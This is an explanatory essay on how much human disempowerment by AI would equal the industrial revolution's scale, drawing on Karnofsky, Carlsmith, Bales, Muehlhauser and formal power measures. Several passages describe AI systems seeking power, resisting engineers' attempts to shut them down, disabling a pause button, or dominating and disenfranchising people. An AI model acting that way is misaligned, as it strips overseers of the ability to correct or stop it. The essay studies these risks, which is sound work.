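# How much human disempowerment would make advanced AI a change comparable to the industrial revolution

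## What do "transformative AI" and "human disempowerment" mean?

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The industrial revolution was the shift to mechanised production that began in Britain around 1760, together with the worldwide changes in living standards and power that followed. Economists can look for a change of that size in growth rates and wages, but AI could also change who makes decisions. Suppose AI systems ran most companies and governments and no person could overrule them, but people lived comfortably, with good housing and medicine and little need to work. Would that be as large a change as industrialisation?

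Researchers have described outcomes close to this one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic means of regaining it. They allow that people might still survive and prosper materially. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a less comfortable outcome, in which AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, while goods that depend mainly on cheap machine thinking, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, stay abundant. Markets might also stop supplying resource-intensive goods to people who receive little of the economy's income. The example therefore assumes that people stay comfortable, in order to separate the loss of control from the loss of welfare, but nobody has shown that this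 comfort would last.

### Karnofsky's definition

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to explain what its AI funding was for. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) judged developments by how many people they affect and how deeply. He concluded that the most important in history were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution. The definition includes no figure for economic growth, and it covers both good and bad transitions.

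Karnofsky recognised that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some further technology, and people eventually come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
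- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky thought that AI fitting one of these descriptions would "likely (though not certainly)" be transformative in the rough sense, and he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The descriptions of science and of surveillance also include the comparison with the industrial revolution, so they can't help someone decide whether a given change is that large. The description of jobs avoids this problem, but it concerns what AI could do, so AI might meet it even while law or custom kept most people in work.

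The description of surveillance and weapons is the most relevant to lost control, because these can be used to rule people as well as to produce things. Karnofsky gave the example of AI that dramatically improves surveillance, which might qualify as transformative without being able to do everything humans do, depending on how events played out. The 2016 post has no threshold for how much control people would have to lose.

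Other definitions of transformative AI don't compare the change to a historical one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), cited in a survey by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, include any AI that could cause practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life. Convergence Analysis's own definition requires significant, irreversible changes that reach all of society. One of its examples is a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and then maintains an extremely stable regime. A permanent loss of human control would meet both definitions fairly easily, since they depend on breadth and permanence. Karnofsky's definition is harder to meet because it also requires the change to be as big as industrialisation.

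It is easy to underestimate how large a change must be to count as transformative. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. He suspected this was partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war, so even a major historical upheaval can fall short of the definition.

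AI can count as the cause of the change before the change is complete. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect to see an impact of this size in full within a few decades. It thought that AI developments in that period might make the impact more or less inevitable, much as the effects of industrialisation may have been all but certain by 1810, before most of them had occurred. The organisation still uses the term and has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026), one of its deputy directors, explained to family and friends why the prospect was worrying.

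### Power, and losing it

The usual definition of power in this literature comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which defines it as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. The philosopher Adam Bales adopts the same definition in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and gives money as an example. A woman with savings can move house, sue her landlord or pay for a political campaign, even if she didn't know which of these she would want when she was saving. Weapons, knowledge and official authority work in much the same way.

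Human disempowerment is the loss of people's power over their own lives or over the course of society. It can be partial or complete, and Bales divides it into three forms, one of which is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. An elderly man loses power over his own life, for example, when his children take over his bank account, sell his house and choose where he will live. This is true even if he eats better and has more company than before, because his wishes no longer decide anything important.

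A person can take direction from someone else without being disempowered. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for the good of their careers. Nobody would say this coach disempowers the team. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI: people who delegate decisions may still be in charge if they keep effective rights to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. So the opening example depends heavily on the condition that no person could overrule the machines. A central bank that lets software set interest rates, but could switch it off, has delegated a task. If the bank could no longer switch it off, or no longer had anyone who understood how to set rates without it, it would be wrong to say the bank had only delegated a task.

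Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. He leaves open the possibility that sharing power with AI, deliberately and with full knowledge, might turn out to be right. Disempowerment could come from many competing AI systems as well as from a single AI ruler. He observes that chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans, even though no one human or human institution governs the world.

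"Disempowerment" is also used in a much smaller sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, applies the term "situational disempowerment" to a person whose perception of reality becomes distorted, or whose value judgements and actions become inauthentic. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and an assistant might nudge them towards one set of values without their noticing. The person's underlying capacities can stay intact, and they could still have the same vote, job and possessions as before. Many such cases might add up to something larger, but counting them would not by itself measure a loss of control over society.

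### Power-seeking and APS systems

Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power. Carlsmith uses an everyday example to show that people are more likely to seek power when it is easy to get. Most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They need not be greedy or ambitious to do that, because money is useful for almost anything they already want.

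Carlsmith worries about AI systems seeking power in ways their designers did not intend, because of problems with the systems' objectives. He distinguishes this from ordinary harmful malfunction. If an AI system managing an electrical grid for two towns sent electricity to only one of them in certain storms, it might do serious damage, but it would not be seeking power. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to take the grid out of its control.

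An OpenAI experiment shows how AI agents can learn to seek resources without being directly rewarded for it. Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. For example, hiders locked blocks in place to seal a room, and later locked away the ramps that seekers were using to get in. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. The experiment is weak evidence about what more capable systems would do in the real world.

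His argument concerns systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls them APS systems.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system need not match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems that together automate the tasks more or less fully. He set this bar low on purpose and accepted that some systems above it might pose little threat.

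Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. A person does this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. A thermostat does not, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Roughly, such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge when planning. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets Carlsmith's standard for planning but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

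### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith arranged his argument as six premises about the period up to 2070. Each one after the first takes the earlier ones as given.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, meaning that some actor could afford to build them for what they return.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
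4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in total, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation.

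The comparison with the industrial revolution concerns premise 5, and Carlsmith remarks in passing that AI progress which disempowered all humans would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Premise 6 adds the judgment that this outcome would be bad. Someone who expected AI systems to govern well could reject that judgment and still agree that the change was enormous. Bales, too, mostly sets aside how undesirable each form of disempowerment would be, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control.

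### AI taking power, and people taking it with AI

The premises cover only disempowerment caused by AI systems taking power for themselves. Carlsmith's estimate excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong humans. Bales likewise distinguishes takeover by AI systems, which is his subject, from the possibility that a group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else.

The two causes call for different remedies. If a general used automated weapons to overthrow a government, the weapons might do exactly what their designers and commander intended, without any unintended power-seeking. Making AI systems more obedient would lower the risk that they take power themselves, but it could also make the general's weapons more reliable.

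They also differ in who is left with power. After a successful coup, some humans still decide how society develops, so humanity as a whole has kept its influence even if only a few dozen people exercise it. For everyone else, life could resemble the opening example, comfortable but without a say. Karnofsky's definition does not distinguish between the two cases, since surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive a historic transition whether an AI or a small group of people was in control.

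Humans might also be disempowered without anyone seizing power. Bales mentions that AI systems deployed in more and more settings could make the world too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe dependence building up gradually, with no single decisive incident. There may then be no coup to resist or rogue system to shut down.

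## How large a change was the industrial revolution?

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser compared the years from 1000 BCE to 1760 with the years from 1800 to 2000 on six measures of human empowerment and well-being. He used measures for which he could find or sketch estimates covering most of that span. On all six, the change after 1800 was far larger than any earlier rise or fall.

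He describes the work as his own guesses and opinions, and he chose his measures largely based on what data was available. He also wanted to include happiness and the strength of people's social ties, but researchers began measuring these only recently. The comparison therefore leaves out two of the things many people would say matter most in life.

### The six measures

Life expectancy at birth is a proxy for physical health, because hunger, disease, violence and accidents all shorten lives. Muehlhauser estimates that the world average stayed between about 25 and 30 years before industrialisation. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. By comparison, a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, according to an estimate he cites.

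Most of this gain came after 1900. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, the world average was 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. In 1900, seventy years after the usual end date for Britain's industrial revolution, the average was still only slightly higher than in the best pre-industrial times.

Income per person is a proxy for how much people can buy. In 1990 international dollars, the world average was between about $90 and $200 a year up to 1800. It reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. International dollars adjust for differences in prices between countries, and each 1990 international dollar has the buying power of one US dollar in 1990.

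Average income can rise while the poor gain nothing, and an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone with $50,000 a year. Muehlhauser therefore also used the share of people in extreme poverty, meaning those who live on less than a dollar a day after adjusting for the cost of living. For most of history nearly everyone was extremely poor. Detailed estimates begin only in 1820, when the share was already falling, so for earlier centuries he drew a gently sloping line.

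The other three measures concern empowerment, or people's ability to live the kind of life they want. Muehlhauser gives the example of building a house, which is easier with plenty of energy and power tools, and impossible if other people stop you. He therefore looked for measures of energy, technology and political freedom.

For energy, he used the amount each person captures per day, counting food, fuel and raw materials. The estimates come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the most developed region of the West and of the East at each date. According to Morris's *Social Development* (2010), the Western figure was probably about 32,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1700 and 38,000 in 1800, then rose to 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000.

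Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology. He acknowledges that this is a strange measure to include in a study of well-being, but reasons that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. Wars also left unusually good records. Morris scores the West at 250 points in 2000, Europe at about 0.5 in 1800, and the Roman Empire at 0.12 at its peak. These scores involve a lot of subjective judgement, but even if the true figure for 1800 were ten times higher, capacity would still have grown fiftyfold by 2000.

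The share of people living in democracies is a proxy for political freedom, since democracies tend to respond more to what their citizens want and better protect their rights. The dataset Muehlhauser used begins in 1800, when 0.69% of people lived in a democracy. He entered zero for every earlier year. He admits this is somewhat inaccurate but is confident that better data would look much the same. The share later climbed steeply, though many people still live outside democracies.

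### What someone in 1850 would have seen

The rise in income was slow for the people living through it, though it looks sudden on a chart covering three thousand years. World income per person rose from $195 in 1800 to $300 in 1850, according to Muehlhauser's source. That implies annual growth of (300 ÷ 195)^(1/50) − 1, or about 0.9%. At that rate, income takes about eighty years to double.

Even 0.9% may be too high, because De Long's preferred series includes a large adjustment for new kinds of goods. The figures come from his *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long, an economist, wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on things that people already made before 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on goods that did not exist then, so he multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by a further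 factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

De Long also published a series without the adjustment, in which income was $722 in 1800, $788 in 1850, $1,263 in 1900 and $6,103 in 2000. Income grew about 8.5-fold over the two centuries, compared with about 34-fold in the series Muehlhauser used.

Newer research supports the smaller multiple. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden estimated average world income at $1,174 in 1820, $1,225 in 1850, $2,212 in 1900 and $9,915 in 2000, this time in 2011 dollars. That is also a rise of about 8.5 times, although it starts twenty years later. The annual growth rates implied by the three series are:

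| Period | De Long, with new goods | De Long, without new goods | Bolt and van Zanden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 (from 1820 in the last column) | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 1900–2000 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

In the two series without the adjustment, world average income grew very little in the decades before 1850. Bolt and van Zanden's average rose by only 4% in the thirty years to 1850. In De Long's unadjusted series, income grew more slowly from 1800 to 1850 than it had from 1300 to 1400, although the medieval figures are very uncertain. Growth was much faster in Britain, where income per person rose by about 31% between 1820 and 1850. But no one could have predicted from the world averages that income would be eight times higher by 2000. If AI started a transition of this size, world averages might show little sign of it for decades.

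Growth has continued since 2000. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) reports that average world income rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its starting level. The multiple depends on the end date and the method, so "as large as the industrial revolution" can't refer to one exact number. An eightfold rise in average income by 2000 is a cautious reading of the evidence.

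The figures for earlier centuries are much less reliable. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth, one by De Long and one by the Maddison Project. De Long had no direct evidence of world income before 1820. He noticed that income and population growth had risen together between 1820 and the Second World War, assumed that the same relationship held earlier, and used population estimates to infer earlier incomes.

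So the flat line before 1800 is partly an assumption. But the two estimates of the total change agree fairly well. Maddison's figures, in the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, show income per person rising by about 50% between 1000 and 1820, and De Long's show a rise of a little under 50% between 1000 and 1800. Incomes also differed between regions and periods. Muehlhauser cites the historian Willem Jongman's view that they ranged from near subsistence to about three times that level, which is still a much smaller difference than the increase that followed.

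### A reverse industrial revolution

Losing control to AI might make the world worse, so it matters how bad a change would have to be to count as transformative. Muehlhauser imagines a "reverse industrial revolution", in which human well-being falls roughly to its pre-industrial level, or lower, within a century or two. An exploding star that killed everyone on Earth would obviously qualify, but he wanted to know how much smaller a catastrophe would be enough.

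He listed the deadliest events in recorded history that lasted three decades or less. The Black Death killed the largest share of humanity, about 9.7% between 1345 and 1353, followed by Genghis Khan's conquests at about 9.5%. The Second World War killed about 2.9%. None of these events reversed the long-run trends in his measures, and none seems to have had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. By his account, then, no negative change in recorded history was large enough to be transformative.

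These death tolls are rough. For the Black Death, Muehlhauser took a middle value between a low estimate of about 21 million deaths (about 5% of the people then alive) and a high one of about 68 million (about 18%).

Without a precedent, he had to guess at a threshold. He gave less weight to medieval disasters, because they struck societies where incomes were already low and roughly stable, and a modern growing economy might be easier to derail. The worst disaster since industrialisation, if the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic count as one event, killed about 4.1% of humanity but did not come close to reversing the gains. He guessed that he should start to worry seriously about a loss four times as large, 16.4%, which he rounded to 15% to avoid false precision. That was about 1.1 billion people at the time.

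Muehlhauser calls his choice to multiply by four somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying by three would have given about 12%, and by six about 25%. The history suggests only that losing 4% was not enough. The 15% figure marks the point at which he would begin to worry, not the point at which he expects civilisation to collapse.

Counting deaths does little to measure a loss of control, since people can lose all their influence without anyone dying. Muehlhauser recognises this, and writes that global authoritarian rule could qualify without killing a billion people in a few decades, if it bent "the curves of human well-being" enough. A regime that made people poorer and shortened their lives would bend most of his curves. One that kept them rich and healthy might bend only the curve for democracy, and he does not discuss whether that would be enough.

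Muehlhauser's charts would also not show a disaster that prevented an improvement. If some ancient catastrophe stopped an industrial revolution that was about to begin, the charts would just show a flat line. He doubts that this ever happened. The Greeks had a working steam engine and some modern-looking science, yet they did not industrialise, presumably because other conditions were missing. The possibility matters more for the future. If AI systems took control and living standards then stayed where they are now, the charts would stay flat even if people had lost the chance of something much better.

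### Three levels of transformation

Muehlhauser's charts show how large the change was but don't provide a scale for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed one in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They thought people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, which they separated using three criteria.

The change must first be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. For example, societies could not give up electricity now without a catastrophic loss of life. Irreversibility alone does not make a change important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that the QWERTY keyboard has survived since the 1870s even though many people now think its layout is poor. Irreversible changes also differ in breadth, or how many parts of life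 they affect, and in extremity, or how large the effects are.

They use these criteria to define three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could cause practically irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education. The historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- **Transformative AI** could cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. The comparisons are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
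- **Radically transformative AI** could also have effects extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The comparisons are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Their "transformative AI" is therefore a much smaller change than Karnofsky's. It is the middle level that Convergence Analysis quoted, and AI could reach it by becoming as useful as electricity. Only their "radically transformative AI" matches the sense of "transformative" that involves a comparison with the industrial revolution. A reader who missed this could easily mistake a forecast of the smaller change for a forecast of the larger one.

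The top level allows for disempowerment in a way that Muehlhauser's charts do not. Under its second condition, AI could qualify by reversing a trend that seemed permanent, even if income and life expectancy did not change radically. The long spread of self-government might be such a trend, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not give this example. Someone would first have to show that people had good reason to think the spread was permanent.

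They are also unsure how to classify AI used for political control. They place surveillance and autonomous weapons at the lowest level because the effects might mostly concern policing, privacy and war. But they accept that someone could argue for a higher level if surveillance produced a very durable authoritarian government or autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. The right level depends on how far the effects would spread, which a classification can't determine in advance.

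Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's work is not an independent check on Muehlhauser's. They cite his study when they discuss changes in well-being, and they illustrate the scale of industrialisation with De Long's income estimates and Morris's scores for war-making. If those sources exaggerate the change, both accounts will too.

### Problems with the yardstick

Muehlhauser assumes that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the changes on his charts, though he says this is quite plausibly wrong and would be hard to prove. Many of the gains came decades after 1830. He thinks this may be because industry took time to spread, and each region then needed more time to turn it into better lives.

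This doubt can make the comparison with AI unfair, though it does not make the changes smaller. People in this debate usually credit the industrial revolution with nearly everything that followed it, but credit AI only with what it causes. If industrialisation caused half of the gain in life expectancy, then AI that caused a gain half as large as the total would have done as much for health as industrialisation did.

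World averages also hide large differences between regions. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that average income had grown about tenfold by 2010, but very unevenly. According to later estimates by Bolt and van Zanden, average income in Western Europe doubled between 1820 and 1900, from $2,307 to $4,724. In East Asia it was $1,089 in 1820, $1,086 in 1900 and still only $1,122 in 1950. Bolt and van Zanden give the 1820 figures for five of their eight world regions the lowest of four quality grades, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Europe and Asia is far too wide to result from such errors.

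Two of the three measures of empowerment leave out most of humanity, because Morris estimated energy and war-making only for the leading regions. He defined social development partly as a community's ability to extend its power at the expense of others. An industrial power's score could rise when it conquered a weaker country, and the index did not include what the conquered people lost. Morris warns that a high score does not mean that people are happier or morally better.

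Democracy is the only one of the six measures that reflects who makes decisions, and it does so only roughly, since a country can count as a democracy while it denies women the vote. Muehlhauser suspects that a chart of voting rights would rise later and more gradually than his chart of democracy. He thinks the share of people who are not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he gave up trying to estimate it. After reading about slavery, he was unsure whether its main decline coincided with industrialisation. Slavery faded in northern Europe during the Middle Ages but peaked in Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

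These weaknesses become serious when the measures are used to detect a loss of control to AI. If AI systems ruled over people who lived comfortably, life expectancy and income would be high and poverty would be low. Energy use and war-making capacity might also rise, since both depend on what a society can do, regardless of who controls it.

The democracy measure could fall to zero, but it was also close to zero in 1750, when a small number of people ruled. It would therefore give nearly the same reading for a world ruled by kings and a world in which no human had any power. If elections continued and the winners approved whatever the AI systems recommended, the measure might not fall at all.

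## What forms can disempowerment take, and can it be measured?

Muehlhauser's charts mostly track welfare and production, so a threshold for disempowerment needs a measure of control. Control is harder to measure than income, partly because people can lose one kind of control and keep another.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, which correspond to different meanings of power. Domination involves illegitimate power over someone, meaning the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do. Such power may be illegitimate because, for example, whoever holds it can ignore the interests of the people under it. Incapacitation is the loss of power to do things, especially to find food and shelter, form friendships and build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

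Each form of disempowerment can happen without the others. Suppose an AI system manages a port and threatens to sack dockers unless they work shifts they never agreed to. The dockers have good homes and decent wages, and human voters still choose the country's laws, so they suffer domination but neither of the other two forms. Or suppose AI-run companies outbid a farming district for its water, and the farmers can no longer make a living. The farmers suffer only incapacitation, because nobody gives them orders and human governments still run the world.

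To illustrate disenfranchisement, Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy and build a far larger civilisation. Nobody orders people about, but they have no say in most of what happens. Some would deny that this is disempowerment. Bales leaves the question partly open, because he thinks the answer depends on how bad the outcome would be.

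The comfortable world in which no person could overrule the machines also disenfranchises people. Whether it involves domination depends on whether unused power counts. On one philosophical view, a master dominates a slave even if he never gives an order, because he could. Bales thinks powerful AI systems would quite clearly dominate people in this sense, so he focuses on whether they would use their power.

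### What each form requires of AI systems

Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a lot of power, which critics dispute, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. If AI systems gained power over people, people would lose power, since one party can't dominate without another being dominated. But AI systems could gain power to do things without people losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, for example, but the patients who recover can also do more than before. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power to do things, so it does not show by itself that people would lose any.

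AI systems might still want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down. Bales points out that this requires a middling level of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this zone, though they might leave people alone after that. It is also possible that any system able to control people would already be too strong to need them, in which case the zone doesn't exist.

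Domination is most likely if force works better than trade. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people might find allies among other AI systems, so paying people could be safer. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI employer that paid well could still dominate its workers. On one view, it would dominate them unless it used its power in order to benefit them. On another, it would not dominate them as long as they benefited, whatever its reasons.

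Incapacitation depends more on the systems' goals. A stock-trading system might have the goal of advising on one trade within the next minute, or of making as much money as possible, forever. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped. A system with modest goals needs few resources and could tolerate some human interference. A system with a very broad goal might try to take nearly everything, including what people need to live. It could do this without controlling anyone, so the Goldilocks zone does not matter here.

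Disenfranchisement, too, is much more likely if AI systems have broad goals, because a system with a small task has little reason to steer civilisation. But Bales mentions that many systems with modest goals could form a coalition if seizing control were easy enough, or their separate actions could add up to a loss of human influence even if none of them had that goal.

Bales concludes that the most radical disempowerment would require AI systems far more capable than humans, pursuing very broad goals without limit, whose goals people had failed to control. He considers the existing arguments for these claims speculative and the matter unsettled. His conclusion covers only AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets aside the combined effects of many modest systems, which he says would need a separate paper. His argument therefore doesn't show that a gradual loss of control, with the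 economy, culture and state each weakening people's influence over the others, would require such extreme AI.

### Degree, scope, duration and who gains

A threshold for disempowerment has to specify the size of the loss as well as the form of power lost. Size depends on the degree of the loss (how much control people lose), its scope (how many people lose it, and over which decisions) and its duration.

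How much control people lose, how many people lose it, and how long the loss lasts can vary separately. A prisoner in solitary confinement loses almost all control over his life, but he is only one person. In a strict lockdown, a whole country loses some freedom of movement for a few months. An empire might take over a colony's taxes and foreign policy for a century while leaving village life mostly alone. Ranking these losses requires first deciding how much each quantity matters.

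It also matters who gains the lost power. It might go to a few people, to AI systems, or to nobody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses a launch in which a rubber seal failed in the cold. The engineers lost control of the outcome, but no one else gained it. Something similar could happen if AI made an economy too complicated for any human or machine to steer.

### Power as the range of goals within reach

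Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proposed a mathematical measure of power. They asked how well an agent could do, on average, across many different goals that it might have:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, and R(s) is the reward for being in it, given a particular goal. V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect, starting with R(s), if it acted as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting situation, which the agent cannot change, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

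Suppose a school leaver can become a farmer, a nurse or a soldier, or emigrate, and must stick with her choice. Nobody knows what she will want, so each option gets a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. She picks the best one. In this simple case, the formula gives her power as the average value of the best option, which is n/(n + 1) for n options. With four options, her power is 4/5, or 0.80. If AI-run armies stop recruiting humans and the borders close, she has two options left and her power falls to 2/3, or about 0.67.

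She has lost half her options but only a sixth of her measured power. If she could only farm, she would still score 0.50, because farming might happen to suit her. If we count only her power above that minimum, it falls from 0.30 to 0.17, a drop of 44%. The same event can therefore look small or large depending on where the scale starts.

The result also depends on which goals are included in the average. If she could only ever want to be a nurse, only the loss of that option would disempower her, and it would do so completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of goals. With a suitable choice, even a state that the agent can never leave gets the highest possible score.

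### Adding up the power of many people

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure of human power that covers a whole population. They designed it as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase that power without having to guess what people want.

They measure each person's power in bits:

power = log₂ of the sum, over goals, of pᶻ

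In this formula, *p* is the probability that the person would achieve a given goal if she pursued it. The exponent *z* is greater than 1, and they set it to 2 in their experiment. If she is certain to get whatever she chooses, her power is the base-2 logarithm of her number of options. The school leaver has 2 bits of power with four options, 1 with two and 0 with one. Going from four options to two therefore halves her power on this measure but reduces it by a sixth on Turner and colleagues' measure, and neither figure is more correct.

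The exponent gives extra weight to reliability. Suppose she could choose only between two lotteries, one with even odds of farming or nursing and the other with even odds of soldiering or emigration. All four outcomes would still be possible, but the sum would be 4 × (½)² = 1 and her power would be 0 bits, as if she had no choice. The measure also allows for human error, so a very long list of options can reduce a person's power if she is likely to choose badly from it.

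The next step is to combine everyone's scores. Suppose 100 people each have four options, and then AI changes the economy. Ninety people are left with two options each, while the ten who own the AI systems now have 4,096 each. Four ways of adding up the result give very different answers:

| Method | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of options | 400 | 41,140 | About 100 times higher |
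| Total bits | 200 | 210 | 5% higher |
| Average of Turner and colleagues' measure | 0.80 | 0.70 | About 12% lower |
| Heitzig and Potham's total (nearer zero is better) | −25 | −45 | Much worse |

For the last row, each person contributes minus one divided by their number of options. This omits an exponent in the full formula that would not change the ranking here. The ninety losers alone contribute −45, so no gain to the other ten could make up for their loss.

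AI has empowered humanity according to the first two methods and disempowered it according to the other two. The facts are the same in every row, but the methods differ in how much weight they give to gains by the powerful. Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose a formula that discourages concentrating power in a few hands. That is a moral choice, and anyone who sets a threshold for human disempowerment has to make a similar one.

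They also wanted to protect people from losing their last real choice. Under their formula, if one person goes from two options to one, no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can compensate, but gains to many people can. If 100 people went from four options to eight, the score would rise by 12.5 points, which is more than the 12 points lost if 24 people went from two options to one. The score could therefore rise even if a large majority gained modestly while a minority lost all control.

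Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small simulated grid where a locked door kept a human from reaching a goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But their analysis of other situations suggested that a robot with this objective would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also disable its pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. People could then score highly on the measure even though they couldn't stop the robot that gave them their options.

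### Graded scales of loss of control

Policy researchers usually write about "loss of control" and sort it into grades. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that early work on AI safety mostly treated it as all or nothing, and argues that it varies in both severity and time. One expert interviewed for that paper complained that the term covers a very wide range, since even a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions technically counts.

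Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) proposed three degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. "Deviation" causes limited harm that people can easily contain. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage that is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict loss of control" is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction. The degree depends on the harm's severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt).

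A review of 130 published works found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, which the review used as a proxy for both severity and persistence. It classified eight of these as bounded loss of control and four as strict. On its logarithmic scale, damage of $1 scores 0, about $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from a US government assessment of national risks.

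The scale uses one dollar figure for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so it can't separate a short disaster from a long one that costs the same. Stix and colleagues say that economic damage may not be the perfect measure, and they exclude human disempowerment from their report because of its uncertain nature. If AI systems took permanent control and ran the economy well, there might be no economic damage. The event could then score close to zero on the scale, even though they place the boundary of strict loss of control at the point where humanity completely loses control over its future.

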